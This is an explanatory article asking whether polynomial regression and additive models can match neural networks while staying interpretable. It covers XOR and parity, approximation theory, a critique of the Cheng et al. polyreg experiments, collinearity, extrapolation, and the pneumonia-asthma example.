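# Can interpretable non-linear models, such as polynomials, match neural networks on complex tasks?

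## What interpretable means, and why linear models fail on complex tasks

Supervised machine learning fits a formula to examples with known answers so that the formula can predict the answer in new cases. The formula is called a model, and the numbers adjusted during fitting are its weights. Its inputs are called features, such as a patient's age, the brightness of one pixel, or the number of times a word occurs in a message. Each learning method searches only a particular set of functions, called a model class, such as all linear functions. The choice of model class determines much about the model's accuracy and readability before any data come in.

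Linear models, the simplest class in wide use, multiply each feature by a weight and add the results to a constant: y = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The weight on age is the change in the prediction for each extra year of age, whatever values the other features have. This makes the model easy to interpret, but it also means the model cannot represent interactions, in which the combined effect of two or more features differs from the sum of their separate effects. Many problems involve interactions; for example, a drug may be harmless alone but dangerous with alcohol.

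Polynomials can represent interactions between features because they add products of features to a linear model's weighted sum. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of features, counting repeats, multiplied together in any term, so 3x₁x₂ and 5x₁² both have degree 2.

Neural networks model interactions differently. They consist of layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed non-linear function, called an activation function. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression* treats linear regression as a single artificial neuron, a network with one unit and no activation function. Stacking more such units still gives a linear model, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum. With activation functions, networks can represent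 very complicated interactions, and they now dominate image recognition and language modelling. They are also the standard example of a black box, a model whose predictions people can observe but whose workings they cannot read.

Can polynomials or other structured non-linear models match the accuracy of neural networks and stay interpretable? The answer depends on what "interpretable" means and on what linear models miss.

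### Readable, and analysable from the weights

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several ideas that researchers call interpretability. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can grasp the whole model and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. He calls it decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) picks out the patients with high blood pressure. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Linear models have it because their training provably converges to a unique solution, which we cannot prove for deep networks. Lipton separates all three from post-hoc explanation, which means explaining an opaque model's predictions after the fact. Such explanations can be useful, but they can also be plausible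 and wrong.

Two properties matter most for comparing polynomials with networks, and neither exactly matches an item on Lipton's list. A model is readable when a person can tell from its displayed parts what each contributes to a prediction. This is roughly decomposability, plus enough simulatability that there are not too many parts. A model is analysable from the weights when algebra on its weights yields exact facts about its behaviour, whether or not anyone can read it. Lipton has no term for this, and the closest is algorithmic transparency as later writers use it. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies that term to how the model generates its output rather than how it is trained, and requires only that a user can inspect the model through mathematical analysis. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts this usage.

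A linear model with a million features is easy to analyse, but too large for a person to read. If every feature may move by up to ε, the prediction can move by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), where the w terms are the model's weights, and some combination of moves reaches that limit. A computer can calculate this exact bound in a fraction of a second, but the calculation doesn't give anyone an understanding of the model. Other models are readable but hard to analyse. For example, a model can add up one curve per feature, with a small neural network computing each curve. A doctor can read the printed curves, although the weights that produce them are as opaque as those in any other neural network.

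How easy a model is to analyse also depends on the question. The coefficient of x₁x₂ in a polynomial shows exactly how much the effect of x₁ changes with x₂ through that term. But finding the largest value of a degree-2 polynomial over a box of inputs is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

Lipton argues that linear models are not automatically readable. In an earlier KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, he imagined a linear model that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of features. With a handful of features, one could explain a diagnosis by naming the largest contributions. With a million, as in genomics, the evidence may be spread across all of them, and naming only the top few would misdescribe the model. Individual weights can also mislead. One would expect sugar intake to have a positive weight, but if blood glucose is also a feature, fitting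 shifts weight to the better predictor, and the weight on sugar can even turn negative. Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and that a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Readability also depends on the features. A loan applicant can understand a weight on "income" but not a weight on the 14th output of some preprocessing step. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) try to measure this by asking people to rate how well they understand each feature in a data set. They take the ten most predictive features and keep the five that people understand best. Lipton had already noticed that linear models often need heavily engineered features to compete with networks that work on raw inputs, so one ends up choosing between a simple model with obscure features and a network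 that uses simple features but is hard to understand.

A polynomial is a linear model whose features include products of the original features, so Lipton's observations about linear models with too many features, or with features that mean little to anyone, also apply to polynomials.

### Exclusive-or and parity

The smallest task on which linear models fail is exclusive-or, which has two features, each 0 or 1. The answer is 1 if exactly one feature is 1, and 0 otherwise.

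| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | Best linear fit | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Least squares, the usual way to fit a linear model, picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. The programming exercise *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks* runs it on these four cases and gets a weight of 0 on both features and a constant of 0.5. The answer is 1 half the time whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same is true of x₂. Neither feature alone carries any information about the answer, so the fit predicts the average for every case.

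A linear model still fails if we require only that its score be positive when the answer is 1 and not positive when it is 0. Adding the requirements for (1,0) and (0,1) gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 0, while adding those for (0,0) and (1,1) gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so a linear rule can get at most three of the four cases right.

Adding one product term fixes this. The polynomial y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is exact, and its coefficients show that each feature adds 1 and that the two together subtract 2. A ReLU network with two hidden units, such as max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), is also exact. A person can trace a network this small, but no single weight represents the interaction, so they have to work through the cases to find it.

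*The XOR Problem* describes exclusive-or as the two-bit case of parity, the function that is 1 when an odd number of its n bits are 1. For three bits the exact polynomial is

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + 4x₁x₂x₃,

and in general there is a term for every non-empty subset of the bits, up to the product of all n. No polynomial of lower degree comes close. Over all 2ⁿ inputs, knowing any n − 1 bits leaves the parity at even odds, since the remaining bit can flip it, and so for every degree below n the best least-squares fit is still the constant 0.5.

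Minsky and Papert (1969) proved a stronger result in *Perceptrons*. They studied machines that run many simple tests on their inputs, take a weighted sum of the results and answer yes if the sum passes a threshold. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* explains the order of such a machine as the number of inputs that any one test may examine at once. On 0/1 inputs, a test of k bits is a polynomial of degree at most k, so order and degree are equivalent. They showed that parity of n bits requires order n, even though the weighted sum only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

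The proof averages the machine's weighted sum over all reorderings of the bits. Reordering does not change parity, so the averaged sum still gives correct answers. It depends only on m, the number of bits that are 1, and it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m runs from 0 to n, the correct answer alternates, so the polynomial crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial with n crossings has degree at least n, so k must be at least n.

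Written out in full as a polynomial in 0/1 bits, the parity of 20 bits has 1,048,575 terms. If each bit is recoded as +1 or −1, the same function becomes a single product, s₁s₂…s₂₀, which is easy to read. So a function's readability depends partly on how it is written. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) allows for this in its formal treatment of interpretability, where one representation of a classifier may count as interpretable while another does not.

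Parity matters in practice because images and text resemble it, at least partly. An edge in an image is a place where one of two neighbouring pixels is bright and the other is dark. If bright is 1 and dark is 0, an edge is the exclusive-or of the two pixels. More broadly, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the cat moves ten pixels or the wall behind it changes from white to black, even though both changes alter the values of individual pixels.

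Negation in language behaves in a similar way. Suppose one feature records whether "not" comes before the adjective in a review, and another records whether the adjective is "bad" rather than "good". The review is favourable exactly when the two features are equal, which is exclusive-or with the outputs swapped. Each further negation reverses the meaning again, just as each additional 1 in a string of bits flips its parity.

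Photographs and sentences differ from the random bits of parity because their single features carry some information. The word "excellent", for example, appears mostly in favourable reviews, and a linear model can use that. Recognising an object also probably doesn't require the product of every pixel with every other. Edges make up corners and corners make up shapes, which suggests many small interactions built on top of one another. But as with parity, no linear model can learn the part of the answer that depends on combinations of features, however much data it has.

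### Universal approximation and the number of terms

The Stone-Weierstrass theorem seems to settle the matter in favour of polynomials. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as one likes, and Marshall Stone generalised the result in 1937. For inputs with d features, the theorem is that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set K of inputs, and any ε > 0, there is a polynomial p with |f(x) − p(x)| < ε for every x in K.

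So for any continuous function that a neural network computes on bounded inputs, some polynomial gives nearly the same outputs. But the theorem puts no limit on the polynomial's degree, and the parity example showed that the degree can be as large as the number of features. Even a function of one feature can require a high degree. The function |x| has a single kink, like ReLU, and Sergei Bernstein worked out in 1914 that the best polynomial approximation of degree k has a maximum error of about 0.28/k on the interval from −1 to 1. An error of 0.001 therefore requires a degree of about 280. The theorem also doesn't apply outside K, where polynomials tend to grow very fast. It isn't a reason to prefer polynomials to networks, since mathematicians proved a matching theorem for neural networks with one hidden layer around 1989. And it proves only that a good polynomial exists, not that anyone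 could find it from a finite number of examples or read it afterwards.

A polynomial of degree k in d features has C(d + k, k) terms, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 8 features and degree 2, there are 45 terms: 1 constant, 8 single features, 8 squares and 28 products of pairs.

| Input | Features | Degree | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small medical table | 8 | 2 | 45 |
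| 28×28 grey image | 784 | 2 | 308,505 |
| 28×28 grey image | 784 | 3 | about 81 million |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 2 | about 11.3 billion |

To sort colour photographs into a thousand categories, a polynomial with every coefficient written out separately would need 11.3 billion coefficients for each category, about 11 trillion in all. Low-rank factorisation avoids this by writing the array of coefficients as a sum of a few products of vectors.

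Statisticians encountered this growth well before they worked with large images. Breiman (2001) estimated that 30 variables and their products up to degree four give about 40,000 features (the formula gives 46,376). He saw this as an opportunity, because each added product makes it more likely that a linear boundary can separate two classes, and support vector machines could use the extra dimensions. The added products can help prediction, but they make the model much harder to read. Reading the 308,505 terms for the small grey image at one per second would take about 86 hours, and the reader still would not understand the model. The polynomial can still be analysed, however, because each coefficient is exactly the strength of one interaction.

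### The claimed trade-off

Breiman is also the standard source for the view that a model cannot be both accurate and interpretable. He wrote that the two are "in conflict" in prediction, and gave linear regression as an example. It shows fairly clearly how the answer depends on the features, but it is usually less accurate than a neural network. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. Random forests, which combine the votes of a hundred or so randomised trees, got A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the result later.

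Breiman compared single trees with forests on ten data sets. The forest made fewer errors on all ten, but the margins varied widely. In recognising printed letters, it cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4%. In predicting diabetes, it cut the rate only from 25.3% to 24.2%, and few doctors would accept an unreadable model for so small a gain. The single trees also came from one method, CART, so the comparison doesn't show how good the best readable tree might be.

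The best-known picture of the trade-off came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for teams considering a bid for funding, Gunning (2016) plotted about a dozen learning techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability, and labelled the explainability axis "notional". Gunning and Aha reprinted a version of the chart in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) and wrote more cautiously that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between the two, with deep learning the most accurate and least explainable and decision trees the reverse. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), and objects that the chart was not based on data. In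 2026, Rossberg and colleagues still described the question as contentious.

Part of the disagreement comes from stating the trade-off loosely. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines it more precisely, as arising when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, add that the choice must be hard, meaning that each option is better in some respect that matters. Under this definition, a trade-off is specific to a task and a standard of accuracy, and one interpretable model that predicts as well as the neural network refutes it for that task. Failing to find such a model is weaker evidence for the trade-off, since the search may have been poor.

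### When restricting the model class costs accuracy

Dziugaite and colleagues explain how the same restriction can hurt on one task and help on another. They do not try to define interpretability. They suppose that somebody has marked out, within a large model class H, a smaller class H_I of models that count as interpretable, and they ask what happens to the error rate on new cases when the learner has to stay inside H_I. The answer comes from splitting that error rate into two parts:

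error of the fitted model = (lowest error of any model in the class) + (excess of the fitted model over that lowest error).

The approximation error is the lowest error of any model in the class, and it does not depend on the training data. The estimation error is the trained model's additional error, which arises because the model is fitted to a finite sample and picks up some patterns that occur there only by chance. Since H_I is a subset of H, its best model cannot be better than the best model in H, so restricting the class never lowers the approximation error. It can lower the estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns. Requiring interpretability therefore reduces accuracy when the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls, and improves accuracy when it rises by less.

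Exclusive-or shows that the effect of restricting the model class depends heavily on which models are removed. Linear classifiers have an approximation error of 25% on this task, and no amount of data will reduce it. Adding the single product x₁x₂ reduces that error to zero. The resulting class is still tiny and readable, and it matches the largest neural network on this task.

Fitting p coefficients to m examples by least squares adds σ²p/m to the squared error on average, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers and the error is measured at the inputs of the training examples. For the table with 8 features, a linear model has 9 coefficients and the full degree-2 polynomial has 45. With 100 patients, the polynomial's extra coefficients add 0.36σ² to the error, so the linear model predicts better unless omitting the squares and interactions adds more than that. With 10,000 patients,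 the extra coefficients add only 0.0036σ², so even weak interactions are worth including. The problem is worse for images. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. A degree-2 polynomial in those pixels has five times as many coefficients as there are images, so infinitely many polynomials fit the training data equally well, and the data alone can't determine which one to use.

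One should not rely too heavily on such counts. Dziugaite and colleagues derive a general bound in which the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the capacity of the class divided by the number of examples. But they note that a fitted model may do much better than the bound, and that the capacity that matters depends on the data. Large neural networks, for example, often have many times more weights than training examples and still predict well on new data.

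Label noise also matters. When some model in the large class is almost never wrong, the class's estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of the usual 1/√m. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a restricted class with an appreciable approximation error may lose this faster rate. Its minimum error is then higher, and it may also approach that minimum more slowly, which can cancel the advantage of being small. This is likely to happen with images and text, because a picture of a chair nearly always has the correct label "chair", whereas two patients with identical medical records may have different outcomes. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, makes the same distinction and denies the trade-off mainly for noisy tabular data.

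Finally, a readable model may exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A₁ or A₂ or A₃", where each part requires certain yes-or-no features to be present or absent. Such a rule is short, and the number of examples needed to identify it grows only in proportion to n, the number of features. But no algorithm can reliably learn rules in this form in time polynomial in n unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem that most experts believe to be different, are the same. One way around this is to rewrite the rule as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "u or v or w". With 20 features there are 64,000 candidate conditions. A simple algorithm learns the list quickly, but it needs more examples, in proportion to n³, and the list it returns may be far too long to read.

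## Polynomial regression against feedforward networks on tabular data

Ordinary polynomials are most likely to match neural networks on tabular data, such as medical records or census returns, where the features are few and each already means something. Polynomial regression is linear regression with powers and products of the features as extra columns. In *Polynomial Regression As an Alternative to Neural Nets*, Cheng, Khomtchouk and colleagues (2018) argued that feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its outputs only to the next, are essentially polynomial regression. They also reported that polynomials did at least as well as networks on every data set they tried. Norman Matloff, one of the four researchers, announced the work in *Neural Networks Are Essentially Polynomial Regression*, a post on his blog Mad (Data) Scientist, and suggested that one may "abandon using NNs altogether".

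### From squared activations to tanh and ReLU

The argument starts with a network that hardly anyone uses. Take two features, u and v, and let the activation function be squaring. A unit in the first layer then computes

(w₀ + w₁u + w₂v)² = w₀² + 2w₀w₁u + 2w₀w₂v + w₁²u² + 2w₁w₂uv + w₂²v²,

which is a polynomial of degree 2. A unit in the second layer squares a weighted sum of such polynomials and so has degree 4. Each further layer doubles the degree, which reaches 2ᴸ after L layers. This network is exactly a polynomial.

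Real networks use other activation functions, such as ReLU or tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Cheng and colleagues argue that a polynomial can approximate these too, by a Taylor series or by the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, and that the same reasoning then applies. They present this argument as informal, and its approximation step needs checking.

A Taylor series builds a polynomial from a function's derivatives at one point. For tanh around 0, it begins x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 − 17x⁷/315. At x = 1, these four terms give 0.746, close to the true value of 0.762. At x = 2, the true value is 0.964, but the sums after one, two, three and four terms are 2, −0.67, 3.6 and −3.3, and further terms increase the error. The series converges only for inputs between −π/2 and π/2, about ±1.57, because tanh becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±iπ/2 and a Taylor series cannot converge farther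 from its center than the nearest such point.

Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression*, tested how much this matters in trained networks. They worked out a formula that turns the weights of a network with one hidden layer into polynomial coefficients. Up to degree 2, the coefficient of x₁x₂ is

g″(0) · Σⱼ vⱼw₁ⱼw₂ⱼ,

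where g is the activation function, w₁ⱼ and w₂ⱼ are the weights from the two features into unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. If the approximation held, one could read a network's interactions straight off its weights.

Morala and colleagues simulated 200 cases with three features and a random degree-2 polynomial as the true relation, trained a network with 4 or 10 hidden units, and compared its predictions with those of the polynomial extracted from it. They repeated this 500 times for each combination of settings. When the inputs to the hidden units stayed near 0, the two sets of predictions were almost identical. When the trained weights pushed those inputs further from 0, the polynomial failed to match the network. The same data could give either result, depending on the random start. Tanh did worst. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, did best, roughly as expected,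 since its series converges out to π, twice as far as tanh's. Raising the degree of the expansion lowered the average error slightly but made the errors much more variable. The method also started to fail as the number of features grew.

The failure of the Taylor series does not refute the argument, because the Taylor series is a poor choice of polynomial. Stone-Weierstrass still guarantees that a good one exists, but the degree it needs matters. For tanh between −5 and 5, the best achievable error falls quickly, by a factor of about 1.36 per extra degree on average. ReLU is much harder to approximate because of its kink. Since ReLU equals (x + |x|)/2, its best error is half of Bernstein's figure for |x|, or about 0.14/k at degree k between −1 and 1. An error of 0.001 therefore takes a degree of about 140, and between −10 and 10 the error at any given degree is ten times larger. Using degree-140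 polynomials in place of ReLU in two layers gives a polynomial of degree 19,600, whereas Cheng and colleagues mostly fitted polynomials of degree 1 or 2.

### The same functions, but different fits

A much rougher approximation can work if one keeps the network's layers. In *Theory of Deep Learning III*, Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018) replaced every ReLU in a network that classifies CIFAR's small colour photographs with a polynomial of degree 10. The training and test errors stayed very similar. The modified network is a polynomial in the pixels, so polynomials are clearly expressive enough for this task.

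But this differs greatly from polynomial regression. Four layers of degree-10 activations give a polynomial of degree 10,000. One of the networks that Poggio and colleagues trained in this way had only about 10,000 weights, while a regression of degree 2 on the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image already needs 4.7 million coefficients for each category. The network can use so few weights because each one helps determine several coefficients, which therefore can't vary independently. Polynomial regression would fit all six coefficients of the squared unit above independently, but in the network three weights determine them, so the size of the uv coefficient is always twice the square root of the product of the u² and v² coefficients.

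Two methods that can approximate the same functions can also learn different ones from the same data. Suppose the training points are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). A single ReLU, max(0, x), and the degree-2 polynomial x(x + 1)/2 both fit these points exactly. But at x = 3 the ReLU gives 3 and the polynomial gives 6, and at x = −3 the ReLU gives 0 and the polynomial gives 3. The Stone-Weierstrass theorem doesn't help to choose between them, so only experiments can settle how accurate low-degree polynomials are.

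### The polyreg experiments

Cheng and colleagues fitted the polynomials with polyreg, an R package they wrote, and trained most of the networks through two other R packages, kerasformula and deepnet. The default kerasformula network had two layers of 256 and 128 units. To discourage overfitting, it used dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step (40% in the first layer). The researchers say they report every data set they analysed except one on missed medical appointments, which they abandoned because no model beat guessing that every patient would turn up. They show results for a few typical network settings and generally leave out those that did extremely badly.

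The table gives each method's best result in the 2019 revision. Higher is better for percentages and correlations, and lower is better for errors.

| What the model predicts | Measure | Degree 1 | Best polynomial | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' wages | mean error, dollars | 25,596 | 24,570 (degree 4, pairwise interactions) | 26,805 (layers of 5, 5) |
| Engineers' occupation | % correct | 37.4 | 38.5 (degree 2) | 34.0 (5, 5) |
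| Year of a song | mean error, years | 7.77 | 7.58 (degree 2) | 7.81 (3, 3) |
| Strength of concrete | correlation | – | 0.869 (degree 2) | 0.608 |
| Printed letter | % correct | 72.9 | 90.3 (degree 2) | 78.3 (50, 50) |
| Length of a taxi trip | mean error, seconds | 581 | 581 (degree 1) | 592 (2, 2, 2) |
| Forest cover type | % correct | 69 | 80 (degree 3) | 75 (reported by a reader) |
| Online course certificate | % correct | 98.7 | 98.7 (degree 1) | 97.5 (5, 5) |
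| Crossfit rank, from 0 to 1 | median error | – | 0.070 (degree 1 plus interactions) | 0.081 (5, 5) |
| Survival, brain cancer | % correct | 65.3 | 65.6 (pairwise interactions) | 65.9 (10) |
| Survival, kidney cancer | % correct | 82.9 | 82.9 (degree 1) | 71.7 (10) |
| Change in county vote, 2012–16 | root mean squared error, points | – | 3.08 | 3.60 (5) |

The polynomials win almost everywhere on these figures, but some of the wins mean little. In the kidney data, 83.7% of the patients were alive, so always guessing "alive" would have beaten every model. For the online courses, guessing that nobody earns a certificate is right 97.3% of the time, and the networks barely improved on that. One feature was the total number of certificates each user had earned. Cheng and colleagues don't mention excluding the course being predicted from that total, and if they included it, a total of zero meant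 the user had not earned that course's certificate. For forest cover, they report that the full degree-2 polynomial was too large for their software, so the 80% at degree 3 presumably comes from a reduced version. On the county vote, a random forest had an error of 2.38 points, well below the errors of both the polynomial and the network.

The "Degree 1" column shows how much the tasks needed a non-linear model. Going from degree 1 to degree 2 raised letter recognition by 17 points. On wages, even degree 4 reduced the error by only 4%, and on taxi trips degree 2 did slightly worse than a linear model. Letter recognition is therefore a real test of whether polynomials can replace networks, while the taxi data hardly tests this.

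### How well did they tune the networks?

A plain linear model beat the best network on six of the nine tasks for which the table gives results for both. This is suspicious, since a network can approximate a linear model when its units stay in the range where their activation functions are nearly linear. Cheng and colleagues suggest that networks lose because users make them too large and they overfit. But overfitting can't explain the result on the song data, where the best network had two layers of 3 units and fewer than 300 weights, fitted to about half a million songs. Poor training or poorly chosen settings are a more likely explanation.

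Many of the networks were also tiny. A network with 5 units in its last hidden layer reduces every printed letter to five numbers before choosing among 26 letters. The first version of the paper gave only one network result for that task, 44.8%, and attributed this to poor performance despite various attempts at tuning. The revision tried more settings and reached 78.3%, which cut the polynomial's lead from 45 points to 12. That result was still weak, since Breiman's single decision tree got 87.6% on letters from the same collection.

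The one independent re-test covers the concrete data, which has 1,030 samples and eight features. In Enthusiasm Curbed's *A Concrete Question* (2019), a blogger trained a simple network for under two minutes, without extensive tuning, and got a correlation of 0.925 between predicted and actual strength on held-out samples (95% confidence interval 0.897 to 0.945). The polynomial had got 0.869, and Cheng and colleagues' two networks 0.608 and 0.546. Based on the squared correlations, the new network accounts for about 86% of the variation in strength, the polynomial for 76% and the better of the old networks for 37%. The comparison isn't exact, because the blogger had not read the whole paper and could not reproduce its split into training and test data, but the whole confidence interval lies above the polynomial's score. Matloff replied, and according to an update to the post, the paper did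 contain an error, though the blogger was still not completely satisfied.

By then the researchers had answered earlier criticism. In Mad (Data) Scientist's *Update on Polynomial Regression in Lieu of Neural Nets*, Matloff announced more detail on the experiments, more theory, a section on what the paper was not claiming, and a first test on images, which several critics had asked for. In the notes to a later version of the package, *polyreg*, Matloff and Mohanty (2022) give milder practical advice. They repeat the argument that networks are essentially polynomials and ask why anyone should put up with the difficulties of training networks, but they concede that "it is not quite that simple" because the number of terms grows so quickly with the degree. They still call their results encouraging.

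I would trust these experiments as evidence that a degree-2 polynomial is a decent first model for tabular data and takes little compute. They are weak evidence that it matches a well-trained network, and the network did better on the one data set where someone compared the two.

### MNIST

The image test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Cheng and colleagues first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the 784 pixels with fewer components, weighted sums of pixels chosen to keep as much of the variation between images as possible. A degree-1 model classified 86.9% of the digits correctly. Degree-2 polynomials reached 98.0% with 35 components, 98.5% with 50 and 98.7% with 100. Interactions between components therefore removed about nine tenths of the linear model's errors.

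The researchers listed no network of their own for comparison. They wrote that the best reported accuracy had been 98.6% when they ran the tests, and was now over 99%. But convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, had passed 99% by 1998. An accuracy of 98.6% is closer to what a feedforward network achieves without convolution or extra training images, and the polynomial performs comparably to that kind of network.

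PCA makes the polynomial small enough to fit. With 100 components, it has 5,151 terms for each digit, instead of 308,505 with the raw pixels. Cheng and colleagues mention a cautious rule that limits the number of terms to the square root of the number of training examples. The polynomial still has about 21 times that many terms, so the rule seems too strict here. PCA also makes the model harder to interpret, because each component is a blend of all the pixels. For example, the coefficient on the product of the 12th and 31st components describes the model exactly but would mean nothing to a person looking at a handwritten 7.

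### Collinearity

Terms are collinear when some of them are nearly weighted sums of the others. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor (VIF), the factor by which this overlap multiplies the variance of a term's fitted coefficient. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the term's variation that a linear regression on the other terms can predict. Analysts often treat a VIF above 10 as a concern.

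High-degree polynomials are prone to collinearity. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that if networks are polynomials whose degree rises with each layer, the outputs within each layer should become more collinear with depth. They measured the average variance inflation factor (VIF) of each layer's outputs in three networks trained on MNIST.

| Units in each hidden layer | First layer | Second layer | Output layer |
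|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 15.0 | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| 64 | 4.4 | 54.4 | 3.3 × 10¹³ |
| 128 | 4.4 | 46.8 | 5.2 × 10¹³ |

The enormous values in the last column probably have nothing to do with polynomials. A digit classifier normally outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1, so any nine of them determine the tenth exactly. The true VIF is then infinite, but rounding can make a computer return a finite number such as 10¹³. The rise from the first layer to the second is real, but it could also occur because training pushes all the units towards the same ten distinctions between digits, whatever their activation function. The measurements are therefore consistent with the theory but don't support it much.

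Collinearity matters more in the polynomial because people would read its coefficients. The small example below has one feature and two slightly different sets of answers.

| x | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 11 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 12 | 12 | 11.8 |
| 13 | 13 | 12.9 |
| 14 | 14 | 14.2 |

Fitting a degree-2 polynomial by least squares gives y = x for the first set and y = 14.2 − 1.4x + 0.1x² for the second. No y value changed by more than 0.2, yet the coefficient of x went from +1 to −1.4. A reader going by the signs would conclude that x raises y in one case and lowers it in the other, although both curves rise over nearly the whole range. Between 10 and 14, x and x² have a correlation of 0.999 and a VIF of 412, so very different coefficients can fit the data almost equally well.

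The problem in this example is easy to fix by subtracting the average. If we write t = x − 12, then t and t² are uncorrelated. The two fits become 12 + t and 11.8 + t + 0.1t², and the coefficient of t is 1 in both. As with parity, the same function is easier to read in one form than in another.

Centring does not help when the features themselves are correlated, as height and weight are. If two centred, normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, each has a VIF of 5.3 in a linear model, which most analysts would accept. In the full degree-2 polynomial, the product x₁x₂ has a VIF of ((1 + 0.9²)/(1 − 0.9²))², or about 91, because x₁² and x₂² together carry nearly the same information as the product. The interaction is often what one hoped to learn from the polynomial, but its coefficient is the least certain. Estimating it as precisely as with uncorrelated terms would take about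 91 times as many cases.

Morala and colleagues found a similar problem when they extracted polynomials from networks. They trained four networks on the same data, generated from a degree-2 polynomial in two features, and changed only the random starting weights. All four predicted acceptably, but the coefficients extracted from them differed widely from one another and from the true ones. Fitting the polynomial directly with polyreg gave coefficients much closer to the true ones. Converting a network into a polynomial can therefore give a short formula whose coefficients depend on the network's random starting weights.

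### Behaviour at the edge of the data

Polynomials that nearly agree within the range of the data can differ greatly outside it. The two fits above agree to within 0.2 between x = 10 and x = 14, but at x = 30 they give 30 and 62.2. Cheng and colleagues reply that if networks are polynomials, as their principle holds, then networks must extrapolate just as badly, and probably worse with each layer.

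A polynomial that approximates a network matches it only within a bounded range. Far from the data, a ReLU network grows at most in proportion to its inputs and a tanh network levels off, while a polynomial of degree k grows like the kth power. The Crossfit results show the difference. For predictions of an athlete's rank on a scale from 0 to 1, the median error was 0.299 for the degree-3 polynomial, 87.3 for the degree-4 polynomial, and 0.081 for the network. The researchers attributed the degree-4 error to severe collinearity.

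They have a better reply for classification. Near the edge of the data, the right class is often nearly certain, so an extreme score may do no harm if it favors that class. But a degree-2 polynomial can also reverse direction. The curve x(x + 1)/2 from the earlier example gives 3 at x = −3, which strongly favors class 1 even though the two nearest training cases belong to class 0.

Polynomials extrapolate well when the true relation is itself a polynomial of the fitted degree. In the test with four networks, Morala and colleagues found that the surface fitted by polyreg stayed almost equal to the true one far outside the data, while the polynomial surfaces extracted from the networks were badly wrong there. They conclude that networks extrapolate worse in such cases. They did not plot the networks' own predictions, but the conclusion is still right for these networks, since a softplus network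 grows at most linearly far from the data and cannot follow a square. They suggest that the better extrapolation of polynomials could be useful for learning physical laws that take a polynomial form.

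## Additive models with pairwise terms, from pneumonia risk to tabular benchmarks

Polynomial regression fixes the shape of every effect in advance, as a line, a parabola or a product, whereas an additive model learns a curve for each feature from the data. The additive model's prediction is the sum of these curves' values for a given input. Some versions also include surfaces for a few pairs of features. A study of pneumonia is the best-known demonstration of what people gain by reading such a model.

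### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

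They did so because another method in the project, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The records did contain this pattern, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that kept their death rate low. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to remove it, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

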